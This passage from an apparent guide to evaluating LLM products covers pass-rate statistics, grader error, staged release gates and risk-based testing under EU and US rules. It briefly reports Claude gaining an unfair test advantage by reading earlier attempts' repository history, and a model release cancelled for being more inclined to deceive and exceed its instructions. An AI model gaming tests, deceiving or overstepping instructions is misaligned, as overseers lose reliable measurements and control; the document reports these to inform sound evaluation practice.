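Trying many versions makes lucky results more likely. Arawjo describes a developer who must choose among eight models and five prompts using 30 test cases. The 40 combinations give 780 pairs to compare. If all 40 were equally good, about 39 pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% significance level unless the developer corrected for the number of comparisons.

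### Estimating a pass rate

A team that wants to know how often a product succeeds needs a range around the measured score. The standard 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of cases that passed and *n* is the number of cases. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. If a product passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, even though 20 cases can't prove that the product never fails.

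In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 cases with known true pass rates, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 cases, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times, also produced intervals that were too narrow. Miller recommends the standard interval for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well there.

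They recommend two alternatives for small test sets. One is Bayesian: start by treating every pass rate as equally likely, then update on the results. The other is the Wilson interval, which has the limits

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The interval covers the true pass rates for which the observed score would not be surprising. For 20 passes out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%. Arawjo's later simulations also support using the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and the bootstrap was again overconfident in them. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

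| Cases | Wilson interval if 80% pass | Lower limit if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 72% |
| 25 | 61–91% | 87% |
| 50 | 67–89% | 93% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 96% |
| 400 | 76–84% | 99% |

The interval narrows slowly, since halving its width takes about four times as many cases.

The refund assistant's 21 passes out of 25 give an interval from 65% to 94%. If the 25 emails were a random sample, the shop could be confident that the assistant saves time, because it breaks even at 40% good drafts. The shop could not be confident that the assistant meets the team's 80% target. The rule that at least 20 of 25 cases must pass is also unreliable near that target. An assistant with a true rate of 50% would almost never pass, and one at 90% would pass 97% of the time. But an assistant at 70% would pass about one time in five, and one at exactly 80% would fail 38% of the time.

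### When nothing fails

If a team tests *n* cases for an unacceptable outcome and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This follows because the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ when the true failure rate is *r*, and that chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. Thirty clean cases therefore rule out failure rates above about 10%, 300 rule out rates above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. Showing that a fault affects fewer than one request in a million would take about three million clean cases, so a team needs something besides testing for very low limits.

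One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. A team that planned to show a rate below 1% with 300 cases would then need about 470 in total, with no further failures.

Only cases where the failure could happen count towards *n*. Only ten of the shop's 25 cases call for a refund. If the assistant gets the amount right in all ten, it could still overpay on up to a quarter of refunds. The supervisor's approval is a better reason to start the pilot than those ten results.

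### Whether the cases resemble real use

These calculations assume that the cases are an independent random sample of the requests the product will face. Hand-picked cases violate that assumption, however many there are. If a team chose 500 cases because they looked difficult, the interval would be narrow, but the measured rate would apply only to the test set.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that certifying a rate requires a description of the intended use precise enough for an independent person to draw random examples from it, a minimum performance level derived from the risks, and a test on fresh random examples. Their position paper criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding a great deal of documentation without requiring such tests. They call it a fallacy that a fixed test set could be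 used for certification, because information about its contents will leak into development.

Doms worked for TÜV Austria, a company that certifies products, and so had a commercial interest in mandatory testing. The point about leakage is still correct, and it applies to the shop's repair of the discount error. Passing the two cases that prompted the repair is weak evidence that the assistant will handle other discounted orders correctly. To estimate the assistant's real success rate, the team would have to settle on a version, draw several hundred recent emails at random and grade all the drafts. The team could add the emails to its stored cases afterwards, but could not use them to certify the next version.

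A team can still test difficult cases more often than they occur, provided it weights the results to correct for this. Suppose discounted orders make up 10% of emails, and the shop randomly draws 50 of those and 50 of the others. If 60% of the discounted cases and 90% of the others pass, the plain average is 75%. Weighting each group by its share of the mail gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%. This works only if cases are drawn at random within each group and each group's share is known, and the shop's hand-picked cases meet neither condition.

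Similar cases are another problem. If a language model writes ten versions of the cracked-kettle complaint, the assistant will probably pass or fail most of them together, so the ten provide little more information than one. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the margin of error, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, with three or four questions per passage, the margin grew by only 10%.

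### Running the same case again

The same product can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next, so a score depends on which cases the team drew and on chance variation between runs. Miller expresses the variance of the average score as (*V*cases + *V*runs/*K*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases and *K* is the number of runs of each case. Running each case more times reduces only the *V*runs/*K* term.

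In Miller's example, the model's pass rates on individual cases are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Running 25 such cases four times each would give an estimate as precise as running 50 cases once each. Using the same 100 runs on 100 different cases would halve the variance of that estimate. However many times the team repeated the 25 cases, the estimate would never be more precise than one from 75 cases run once each.

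Repeats are more useful for comparing versions, because running both on the same cases already cancels much of the variation between cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied this on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate samples, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for statistical significance. Using the same problems reduced this to 8 points, and averaging many runs of each reduced it to between 2 and 4. The gain may differ for a product whose replies need judgment, because Wang's tasks had definite right answers.

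Some teams lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get steadier scores. Miller advises against this unless the product will also use the lower setting, because lowering the temperature can change the average score and even increase the variation between cases.

An average pass rate doesn't show whether a product handles the same request correctly every time, as a customer-service agent should. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for such agents, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, which is the chance that *k* runs of a case all succeed, averaged over the cases. If every case has a 75% chance of passing, the chance of three passes in a row is 0.75³, or 42%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, which is 98% for three runs in this example. It suits a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep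 the one that works, but would be a poor measure for an agent that handles refunds.

A team should calculate pass^k for each case, not from the average pass rate. An average of 75% could mean that every case passes three times in four. It could also mean that three quarters of the cases always pass and the rest always fail, which would make pass^3 75% too. Someone can look in the traces for the specific faults behind the second pattern, whereas a product with the first pattern is erratic on every case. To estimate pass^3 for one case, *τ-bench* takes the share of possible three-run groups in which all three runs passed. If four of five runs pass, four of the ten possible groups contain only passes, so the estimate is 40%.

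In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency between runs as separate from accuracy. They tested 15 models and found that accuracy had risen over two years, while reliability, a combined measure that includes consistency, had improved only slightly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gave agents three attempts at each analytical task, found more stable behaviour in places. On one class of tasks, the share GPT-6 Astra passed on all three attempts (pass^3) equalled the share it passed at least once (pass@3). Each task therefore passed every time or failed every time, and the second and third attempts gave no further information about which tasks the model could do.

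Repeated runs also have to be independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking at the history earlier attempts had left in the code repository. Even with a clean start each time, three runs of the toaster case only show how consistently the assistant handles that email. The shop needs another case to learn what the assistant does when the earlier refund was for a different item in the same order.

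### Errors in grading

A grader sometimes fails good replies and passes bad ones, and both mistakes distort the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these mistakes using the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of good replies it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad replies it fails. In the paper's example, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 70%. If 80% of a product's replies are good, this grader passes 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of them all. If only half are good, it passes 60%. It overrates any product with fewer than 75% good replies and underrates any product with more.

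This also makes improvements harder to detect. With the same judge, a true rise from 80% to 85% appears as a rise from 78% to 81%. Detecting it with separate samples takes about 2,800 cases per version instead of about 900.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a measured 78%, this gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 80%. The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled replies, which adds uncertainty. With 30 good and 30 bad labelled replies, the minimum that Husain and Shankar suggest for a final check, the corrected rate is uncertain by about 15 points in each direction. Having the judge grade more replies would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the human labels.

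The correction is least reliable for the least accurate judges, whose results need the most correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and the correction makes any error in the measured rate five times as large.

An LLM judge may also make different mistakes on the two versions. LLM judges tend to favour longer replies, so a prompt that makes replies longer could raise the score without making them better. Arawjo found that statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores often detect differences that do not exist, and that high agreement with people does not rule this out. For marks on a scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass or fail judgments, higher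 agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it. Arawjo advises having people label a random subset of the replies and using those labels to correct the comparison. The judge then adds a modest amount of information. If its scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human labels, combining them with 40 human labels is about as informative as having 60 human labels alone.

No correction helps if the automatic check never reports a failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. A team that trusted the check would have concluded, by the 3/*n* rule, that fewer than 3% of conversations go wrong.

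The cause was partly that the gate never used the scores or notes from an LLM judge. It reported a failure only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge did comment on many faults, and in a larger set it noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The study covers a single product, and few other gates may have this problem. Still, a team that reads only the conversations its grader marked as failures would never discover it, so the team should also read a random sample of those that passed.

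## How evaluation changes from prototype to mature product

A product's age is a poor guide to how well its team has tested it. Anthropic reports that Bolt already had a widely used AI agent when it started building evaluations, which took three months. Other teams write such tests while their product is still a prototype.

It is more useful to define a stage by the question the team must answer next. Each stage ends in a *gate*, a decision point the product passes only if the team has the evidence it specified beforehand.

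### Five stages and their gates

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who grades | To pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Can this approach do the job, and how does it fail? | A few dozen stored cases and a reading of traces | The developer and someone who knows the work well | The latest run contains no unacceptable outcome, and the team can name the main failure modes |
| Internal pilot | Does it help staff who can correct it? | Time saved, drafts changed or rejected, and errors that staff missed | The staff who use it, with an expert regrading a random sample | The product beats the baseline, and staff miss few enough errors that users could do without them |
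| Limited release | Does it work for people who cannot check its answers? | A random sample of live sessions, complaints and attempts at misuse | Experts who did not build the product | Live results match earlier ones, serious failures stay below a stated rate, and the team can withdraw the product quickly |
| General release | Does it work for every kind of user and at full volume? | Results for each group of users, live monitoring and controlled experiments | Code and LLM judges that people have checked, with people grading doubtful cases | No group gets results below the agreed minimum, and monitoring detects known faults |
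| Mature operation | Is it still as good as it was, and do the tests still measure what matters? | Stored cases after each change, fresh random samples and harder cases | The same graders, with an occasional expert audit | There is no further gate, but a new ability or group of users goes back to an earlier stage |

The stages differ mainly in who has to deal with a mistake. In an internal pilot, staff can correct it, but a customer in a limited release may not notice it.

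The shop's two-week pilot with four support staff can measure how often drafts are good far more precisely than the 25 stored cases could. Suppose the staff handle 800 emails and find 656 of the drafts good. That is 82%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 85%. At that rate, the average time per email falls from five minutes to 2.9.

To estimate how many bad drafts staff approve, the supervisor randomly picks 100 approved drafts and decides each case again without looking at the draft. If three of the drafts offered refunds that the policy does not allow, the true rate of such errors among approved drafts is probably between 1% and 8%. The assistant has passed its evaluation as a drafting tool, but the shop has good reason not to let it pay refunds on its own yet.

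A limited release has to be large enough to measure what the team needs to know. Suppose the shop fixes those faults and lets the assistant pay refunds to a random 5% of customers. With 400 emails a week, 40% of which call for a refund, the assistant would pay about eight refunds a week. The shop needs about 300 refunds without an overpayment to rule out an overpayment rate above 1%, which would take almost nine months. With 25% of customers it would take less than two months, but any fault would affect five times as many people each week.

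After general release, experts cannot read every session. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends using an LLM judge to decide which cases people should look at. Clear, low-risk cases go through automatically. People grade cases where the judge is unsure, the labels conflict or a mistake would be serious. They also check a sample of the cases where the judge was confident, since it can still be wrong.

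Once a product is mature, its tests can become too easy. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests consisted of coding tasks done in a single attempt, while the model had improved on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built new tests. When a product passes every test, it may have no serious faults left, or its team may no longer be testing for the faults that remain.

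### Published schemes with levels and phases

Several published schemes also divide evaluation into steps, but the steps differ in kind. One scheme ranks tests by cost, another describes a cycle of work, and a third rates the maturity of a prompt.

Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, sorts tests into three levels by cost. Level 1 consists of unit tests, small checks that code can run quickly. Level 2 is review by people and LLM judges, and level 3 is A/B testing. Husain's example is Lucy, Rechat's AI assistant for estate agents. One of Lucy's unit tests checks that a search returns exactly one home when only one matches the request. Another checks that replies never contain internal record numbers. Rechat has hundreds of such tests and adds more as users find new ways to make Lucy fail.

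Level 2 takes more of people's time. On another project, Husain sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 outputs every few days. The colleague marked each output as good or bad and explained why. Husain revised the LLM judge's prompt until the judge's verdicts were close enough to the colleague's.

The level of a test mostly determines how often a team runs it. Husain often runs level 1 on every code change, level 2 on a fixed schedule and level 3 only after significant product changes. A team with a mature product uses all three levels rather than moving from one to the next. Husain gives no strict formula for when to introduce each level, though he thinks A/B tests usually suit only more mature products.

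Husain has used this scheme in practice, which gives it an advantage over newer proposals. He and Rechat developed it to restart progress on Lucy, which had stalled because fixing one fault kept causing others. However, this is a consultant's account of his own project, and there was no similar team working without the scheme for comparison.

Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, describes a cycle with seven phases. The team

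1. identifies its goals, its budget and the outcomes it cannot accept;
2. turns these into measurable requirements, which Liang calls acceptance contracts;
3. builds the test cases and graders;
4. changes the system;
5. runs the tests repeatedly and has people settle ambiguous results;
6. releases the new version if it passes the gates, and monitors it;
7. turns each failure in live use into a permanent test.

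As in eval-driven development, the team writes the tests before making the change. It may pass them by any means, such as a new prompt, better retrieval or fewer tools. In Liang's example, an assistant answers employees' questions about company policy. A new version may settle more questions without human help, but it fails the gate if it also cites more policies that don't support its answers. If managers release a version that fails a requirement, the system records who approved the exception and what risk remains.

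Liang has only proposed this method. The paper outlines an experiment in which teams of equal size would build the same application with the same models and time. Some teams would write acceptance tests first, some would adjust prompts by feel, and some would run a benchmark at the end. Nobody has reported results from this experiment. The method also depends on writing requirements before seeing outputs, which works better for firm limits than for qualities such as tone.

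*Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) rates a single component, which consists of the prompt and its settings, tests and documentation. Levels 1 to 3 cover the task, the prompt's structure and a trial on representative examples. At levels 4 to 6, the team measures the prompt against known answers, makes its results more consistent and tests it with typos and ambiguous requests. Levels 7 to 9 cover security, integration with other software, and full deployment with continuous monitoring.

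To reach a level, a prompt needs minimum scores overall and on each of five dimensions. In Guinard's example, a prompt scores 68 overall, with 78 for reliability, 83 for resistance to disturbed input, 62 for safety and compliance, 70 for documentation and 55 for cost. It passes Level 4, which requires 65 overall, at least 60 on each of the first three dimensions, 50 for documentation and 40 for cost. With 59 for safety and compliance it would fail, whatever its other scores. Like the shop's list of unacceptable outcomes, the separate minimums stop a good average from hiding a dangerous weakness.

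This scheme is also only a proposal, and Guinard acknowledges that the right thresholds for different fields are an open question. It leaves tests against deliberate attacks until level 7, although a team could try a few on the first day. None of its nine levels includes a trial with a small group of users before large-scale deployment.

Guinard modelled the scale on the technology readiness levels that Sadin and Mankins developed for NASA and described in 1974 and 1995. Those nine levels run from an observed scientific principle to a system that has worked in real missions, and engineers have used them for decades. Google's ML Test Score applies more directly to software. Breck and colleagues published it in 2017 for systems that learn from data, after applying it to production systems at Google. A team earns points for 28 checks on its data, model, infrastructure and monitoring, and its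 final score is the lowest of the four totals. A team with excellent models and no monitoring therefore scores badly. Guinard's scale likewise prevents strength in one area from hiding weakness in another.

### From stored cases to live use

GitHub scans the code it hosts for passwords and access keys left in it by mistake. Many of the resulting alerts are false positives, and developers waste time investigating them. GitHub built an LLM-based system to suppress these false alerts and tested it on stored data before trying it in live use.

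GitHub's goal was to reduce false positives, but suppressing every alert would eliminate them all. A version could therefore advance only if any fall in recall, the share of real credentials that still trigger an alert, stayed within a range the team had set beforehand. It also had to meet limits on speed, cost and reliability. Among the versions that met all these conditions, the team chose the one that removed the most false positives.

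A made-up example shows why the constraint matters. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 300 real credentials and 700 false positives. A system that removes 95% of the false positives leaves 35. If it also suppresses 2% of the real alerts, six credentials that an attacker could use go unreported. The drop in false positives doesn't by itself make that acceptable, because it also depends on what those six credentials give access to.

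GitHub's system removed 95% of the false positives in the offline data while keeping recall within the limit. The team considered this enough evidence to begin online experiments, though not proof of how the system would behave in every live situation. GitHub does not give the recall limit, the number of test cases or the results of the online experiments. The 95% is therefore an offline result and does not measure the reduction that GitHub's customers experienced.

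GitHub also found that live data can mislead a team that takes it at face value. When a developer dismisses an alert, the alert may have been false, or the developer may have already replaced the key, accepted the risk or been busy with other work. The shop has the same problem with its drafts. When an employee rewrites one, the decision in the draft may have been wrong, or only the greeting may have been too stiff. People have to review some of these cases before the team can use the others as evidence.

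### A public service that widened access in steps

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance on the British government's website. Its makers, the Government Digital Service (GDS), have published results at several stages, which few companies do.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) started its generative AI prototype in July 2023. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of a couple of weeks each, after each of which GDS decided what to do next. The first three phases were internal, and in one exercise colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. GDS then tested it with a dozen users and, after good results, invited 1,000. Experts graded a sample of the answers.

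Nearly 70% of survey respondents found the answers useful, but the experts judged that they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, the government's website. In a few cases the system presented invented information as fact. Some users also underestimated the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS could hardly have learned this from internal tests. It kept working on accuracy and did not open the service to everyone.

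Two public pilots followed. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people used a web version and asked 23,838 questions. GDS staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. The second pilot, inside the GOV.UK app, had only 641 users and focused on what GDS had changed since the web pilot. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions and tested how users reacted to different answer speeds.

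Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS credits its data scientists' work and better underlying models, but the two figures do not show how much each contributed. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and many inaccurate answers addressed only part of the question. The account of the pilots does not give the accuracy GDS had required in advance.

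User ratings would have been a poor basis for deciding when to release the system. Of the 157 people who answered the 2023 survey, just under 65% were satisfied with it. In the app pilot's survey, 64% were satisfied and 73% found the answers useful. The comparison is rough, because only 45 people answered the later survey and they were using a different version. But a team that looked only at ratings would have considered the 2023 version about as ready as the one GDS released.

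The pilots also included 508 attempts to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped them all. Even if these attempts were representative of future ones, the result would rule out only success rates above about 0.6%. Attackers also learn from each other, so GDS reasonably describes such attempts as a continuing risk.

On 26 March 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available in the app without publicity, which tested whether the recent pilot's results would hold for people who had not been recruited. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the following weeks, and that performance matched the pilot. GDS officially launched the service on 14 May.

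The graders also changed after the first phases, which relied on human experts. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a later combination of automated tests for each change, expert review of conversation logs, and live monitoring that refers possible problems to people. Each change had to improve at least one of six qualities, such as factual accuracy or completeness, without making the others worse. GDS also ruled out fixes for single questions because the service covers hundreds of thousands of pages.

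### Starting with users' reactions

Anthropic first developed Claude Code, its coding agent, by making rapid changes in response to feedback from its staff and outside users. Later, it added evaluations for narrow qualities, such as how concise the agent was and how well it edited files. It then added evaluations for more complex behaviour, including over-engineering, which means writing more elaborate code than a task needs.

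This order probably worked because the first users could judge the output. A programmer can read the agent's code, run it and throw it away. The shop's customers have no comparable way to check whether a refund follows the policy, and a customer who receives too much has little reason to complain. Anthropic does not report how long each step took or whether earlier tests would have prevented any faults, so the case shows that a successful product can begin this way, but not that this way is better.

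The video-editing company Descript first had people grade its agent's work against three requirements: don't break anything, do what the user asked, and do it well. It gradually shifted most of the grading to LLM judges, which use criteria the product team wrote, and people still check the judges from time to time.

### A developer that stopped its own release

OpenAI develops models on which other companies build products. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes three stages for these models: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed test environments. When staff start to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. For outside users, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

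Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. It was more inclined to deceive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. The cancellation shows that a company under strong commercial pressure will sometimes act on a bad result, but it doesn't test OpenAI's three-stage scheme as a whole, because OpenAI had not yet published it.

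Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects to a private company making it. A developer that sets the tests, runs them and decides how to respond can also ignore the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial answer, in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company. This makes the grading more independent but does not by itself give the assessors power to stop a release.

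### Objections to stages and gates

Products often don't move through the stages in order. An article on LLM applications from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that evaluation should guide development throughout, and recommends a continuous loop in which a team builds, deploys, monitors, evaluates and revises. This is a fair description of daily work, and a team at any of the five stages could follow it. The article gives the example of a startup whose software searches course material for students, and advises making the software useful to staff before offering it to students. The example combines several real projects, so it illustrates the advice but is weak evidence for it.

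If each stage is defined by a question, a product can return to an earlier stage or be in two at once. The shop's assistant may be mature as a drafting tool while its power to pay refunds is still in limited release. If the shop starts selling furniture, which has different rules for collection and damage, staff may need to go back to checking drafts about furniture while the assistant handles kettles as before.

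Gates can also become formalities. Britain's Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that spot checks in live use found higher error rates than the pilot had. Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Open Rights Group is a digital rights campaign group and is critical of the tool, but if its figures are right, the tool stayed in use after the pilot's result had stopped being a reliable guide. GDS, by contrast, made the comparison between pilot and live use part of its decision to launch.

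One sign that a gate works is that it sometimes stops something. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI, cites this as limited evidence that the committee does its job. A product team can look for the same sign in its own records. If every version has passed, or managers have approved an exception each time one failed, the gate probably has no effect on decisions.

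The most serious objection to gates is that they delay learning from users. GOV.UK Chat took almost three years to get from prototype to official launch, and most people could not use it during that time. Real users also taught GDS things that its staff had not anticipated. In the web pilot, for example, some people phrased questions so ambiguously that the system gave no answer. GDS responded by having the system ask them what they meant.

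GDS let a dozen people try its system within about six months, rather than waiting three years, and a thousand more soon afterwards. Its gates limited how many people an error could reach, while the team kept learning from those who had access. The shop can do the same by letting four members of staff use the drafts now and requiring the stricter evidence only before the assistant pays customers itself. If the shop kept a harmless drafting tool from those four people until it had passed 300 cases, it would lose months of useful feedback and protect almost nobody.

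## How risk decides the depth of testing

Once the refund assistant pays refunds itself, a wrong amount can do more harm, even if nothing else about the product changes. The team has to judge that harm before deciding how many cases to run and who should grade them.

### The parts of risk

Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm combined with its probability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a US military safety standard. The EU's AI Act has nearly the same definition, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 9 Risk management system*, an annotated copy of the law.

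A team that has just built a product can't easily estimate either quantity as a whole, but it can assess five things that determine them. Severity is the harm that one error does if nobody stops it. Reversibility is how much of that harm someone can undo. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, it can pay once the customer complains, but money it has wrongly paid may be gone. Frequency of use matters because the same error rate does more harm in a product that handles more requests. The chance that someone notices an error in time depends on who sees the output and whether they know enough to judge it. How far the system acts alone determines whether a person who notices an error can still prevent the harm or only limit it.

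This list leaves out the product's error rate because the tests are supposed to measure it. A team that assigns a low risk tier because it expects few errors has assumed the result of those tests. It is safer to let the consequences of an error decide how much evidence the team needs that the product is usually right.

### From risk to a number of cases

When the harm is money, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a product handles *N* requests a week, someone stops a share *d* of its errors in time, and each remaining error costs *s* on average after any repair. If the organisation will tolerate an average loss of *L* a week, the error rate has to stay below *L* / (*N* × (1 − *d*) × *s*). Since *n* clean cases rule out error rates above about 3/*n*, the team needs about

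*n* = 3 × *N* × (1 − *d*) × *s* / *L*

random cases without a failure. Twice the traffic or twice the cost per error means twice as many cases. Removing a reviewer who caught 90% of errors means ten times as many.

The formula treats errors as independent, although one bad update can make every answer wrong on the same day. It also needs a figure for *L*, which managers must set and testers can't measure. Because the formula uses averages, it is a poor guide to disasters.

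### Three hard cases

A product that could kill someone should be in the highest tier however rare the team believes that harm to be, because the team may be unable to verify a very low rate. Suppose a hospital tool drafts 10,000 medication doses a year, and the team estimates that one in 200,000 would kill the patient if nobody caught it. That is one death every 20 years on average. To show that the rate is really that low, the team would need about 600,000 clean cases, or 60 years of drafts, so a team that multiplied severity by probability and called the risk small would be relying on an assumption. Because more random cases would add little, the team would do better to build cases around each known route to a fatal dose, such as a misplaced decimal point or a child's weight in the wrong unit, and to have ordinary code block any dose above a fixed maximum.

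A travel-booking assistant that always rounds currency conversions up could overcharge each customer by 40 cents. Few customers would notice and none would be badly hurt, but after a million bookings the overcharges would total €400,000. A scheme that considers only the severity of a single error would put this product in its lowest tier. Finding the error doesn't take many test cases, though, because it occurs every time and so appears in the first case whose grader compares amounts to the cent. If it affected only one booking in 1,000, customers would lose €400 in total, and searching for it with thousands of cases would cost more than that.

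Small unfairnesses also add up, but they are harder to find. If a hiring tool scores applicants from one group slightly lower, each decision may look defensible on its own. The team can see the pattern only by comparing results across groups.

The third case is an internal tool whose answers reach people outside the shop. Suppose the shop's staff use an assistant to look up product details, and the shop has barely tested it because only employees use it. One of them asks if a heater is safe in a bathroom and pastes the answer into an email to a customer. The tool is now giving safety advice to the public, which nobody planned. Its tier should depend on where its output ends up, which the shop can check by searching outgoing emails for the assistant's text.

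Rules that classify products by their official purpose can miss this. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification under the AI Act starts from the intended purpose the provider specifies. That description would not include the heater answer.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. For a product built on such a model, the testing duties depend on whether it counts as a "high-risk" system. *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives two ways a system can qualify. The first applies when EU safety law already covers a product and a third party must assess it before sale, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. The second applies when the AI has a use listed in the Act's Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into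 force, amending the AI Act* summarises the listed areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

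*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, they must test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. *Article 15*, also from the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use.

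Neither article gives a number, so the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the number of cases, and has to defend those choices. Nessler and colleagues had criticised a draft of the Act for requiring documentation but not statistically valid tests. The final wording partly addresses this criticism by requiring thresholds, but it doesn't require a random sample large enough to show that a system meets them.

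The legislators left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write specifications for accuracy and robustness, among other subjects. That work is unfinished, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May.

Even finished standards may not set performance thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard for all AI systems can't set thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the families of tests and the form of the evidence, and that a separate profile for each sector set the thresholds. A clinical profile, for instance, could set a minimum sensitivity for a tool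 that sorts patients by urgency.

Bisconti and Galisai are right that one threshold can't fit every sector, but the arithmetic that links a threshold to a sample size is the same everywhere. A general standard could require any provider that claims an error rate below 1% to show about 300 random cases with no failures, or a larger sample if some fail. This would leave open whether 1% is good enough. Their suggestion that safety metrics carry confidence intervals would have much the same effect. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest that standards require a staged release with close monitoring.

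None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment also narrowed the first route into the high-risk class. According to White & Case, AI that only assists users or optimises performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. Providers of high-risk systems will still need a plan for monitoring them after sale. The law firm Steptoe reports that the Commission's template for the plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

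### US federal agencies

The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a single "high-impact" category for AI uses that need extra care. The rules, set out in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, bind federal agencies except the intelligence services.

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, decisions on federal benefits, and the movement of robots that could seriously injure someone. Human oversight does not by itself stop a use from being high-impact. This is sensible because an official who approves whatever the system proposes adds little protection.

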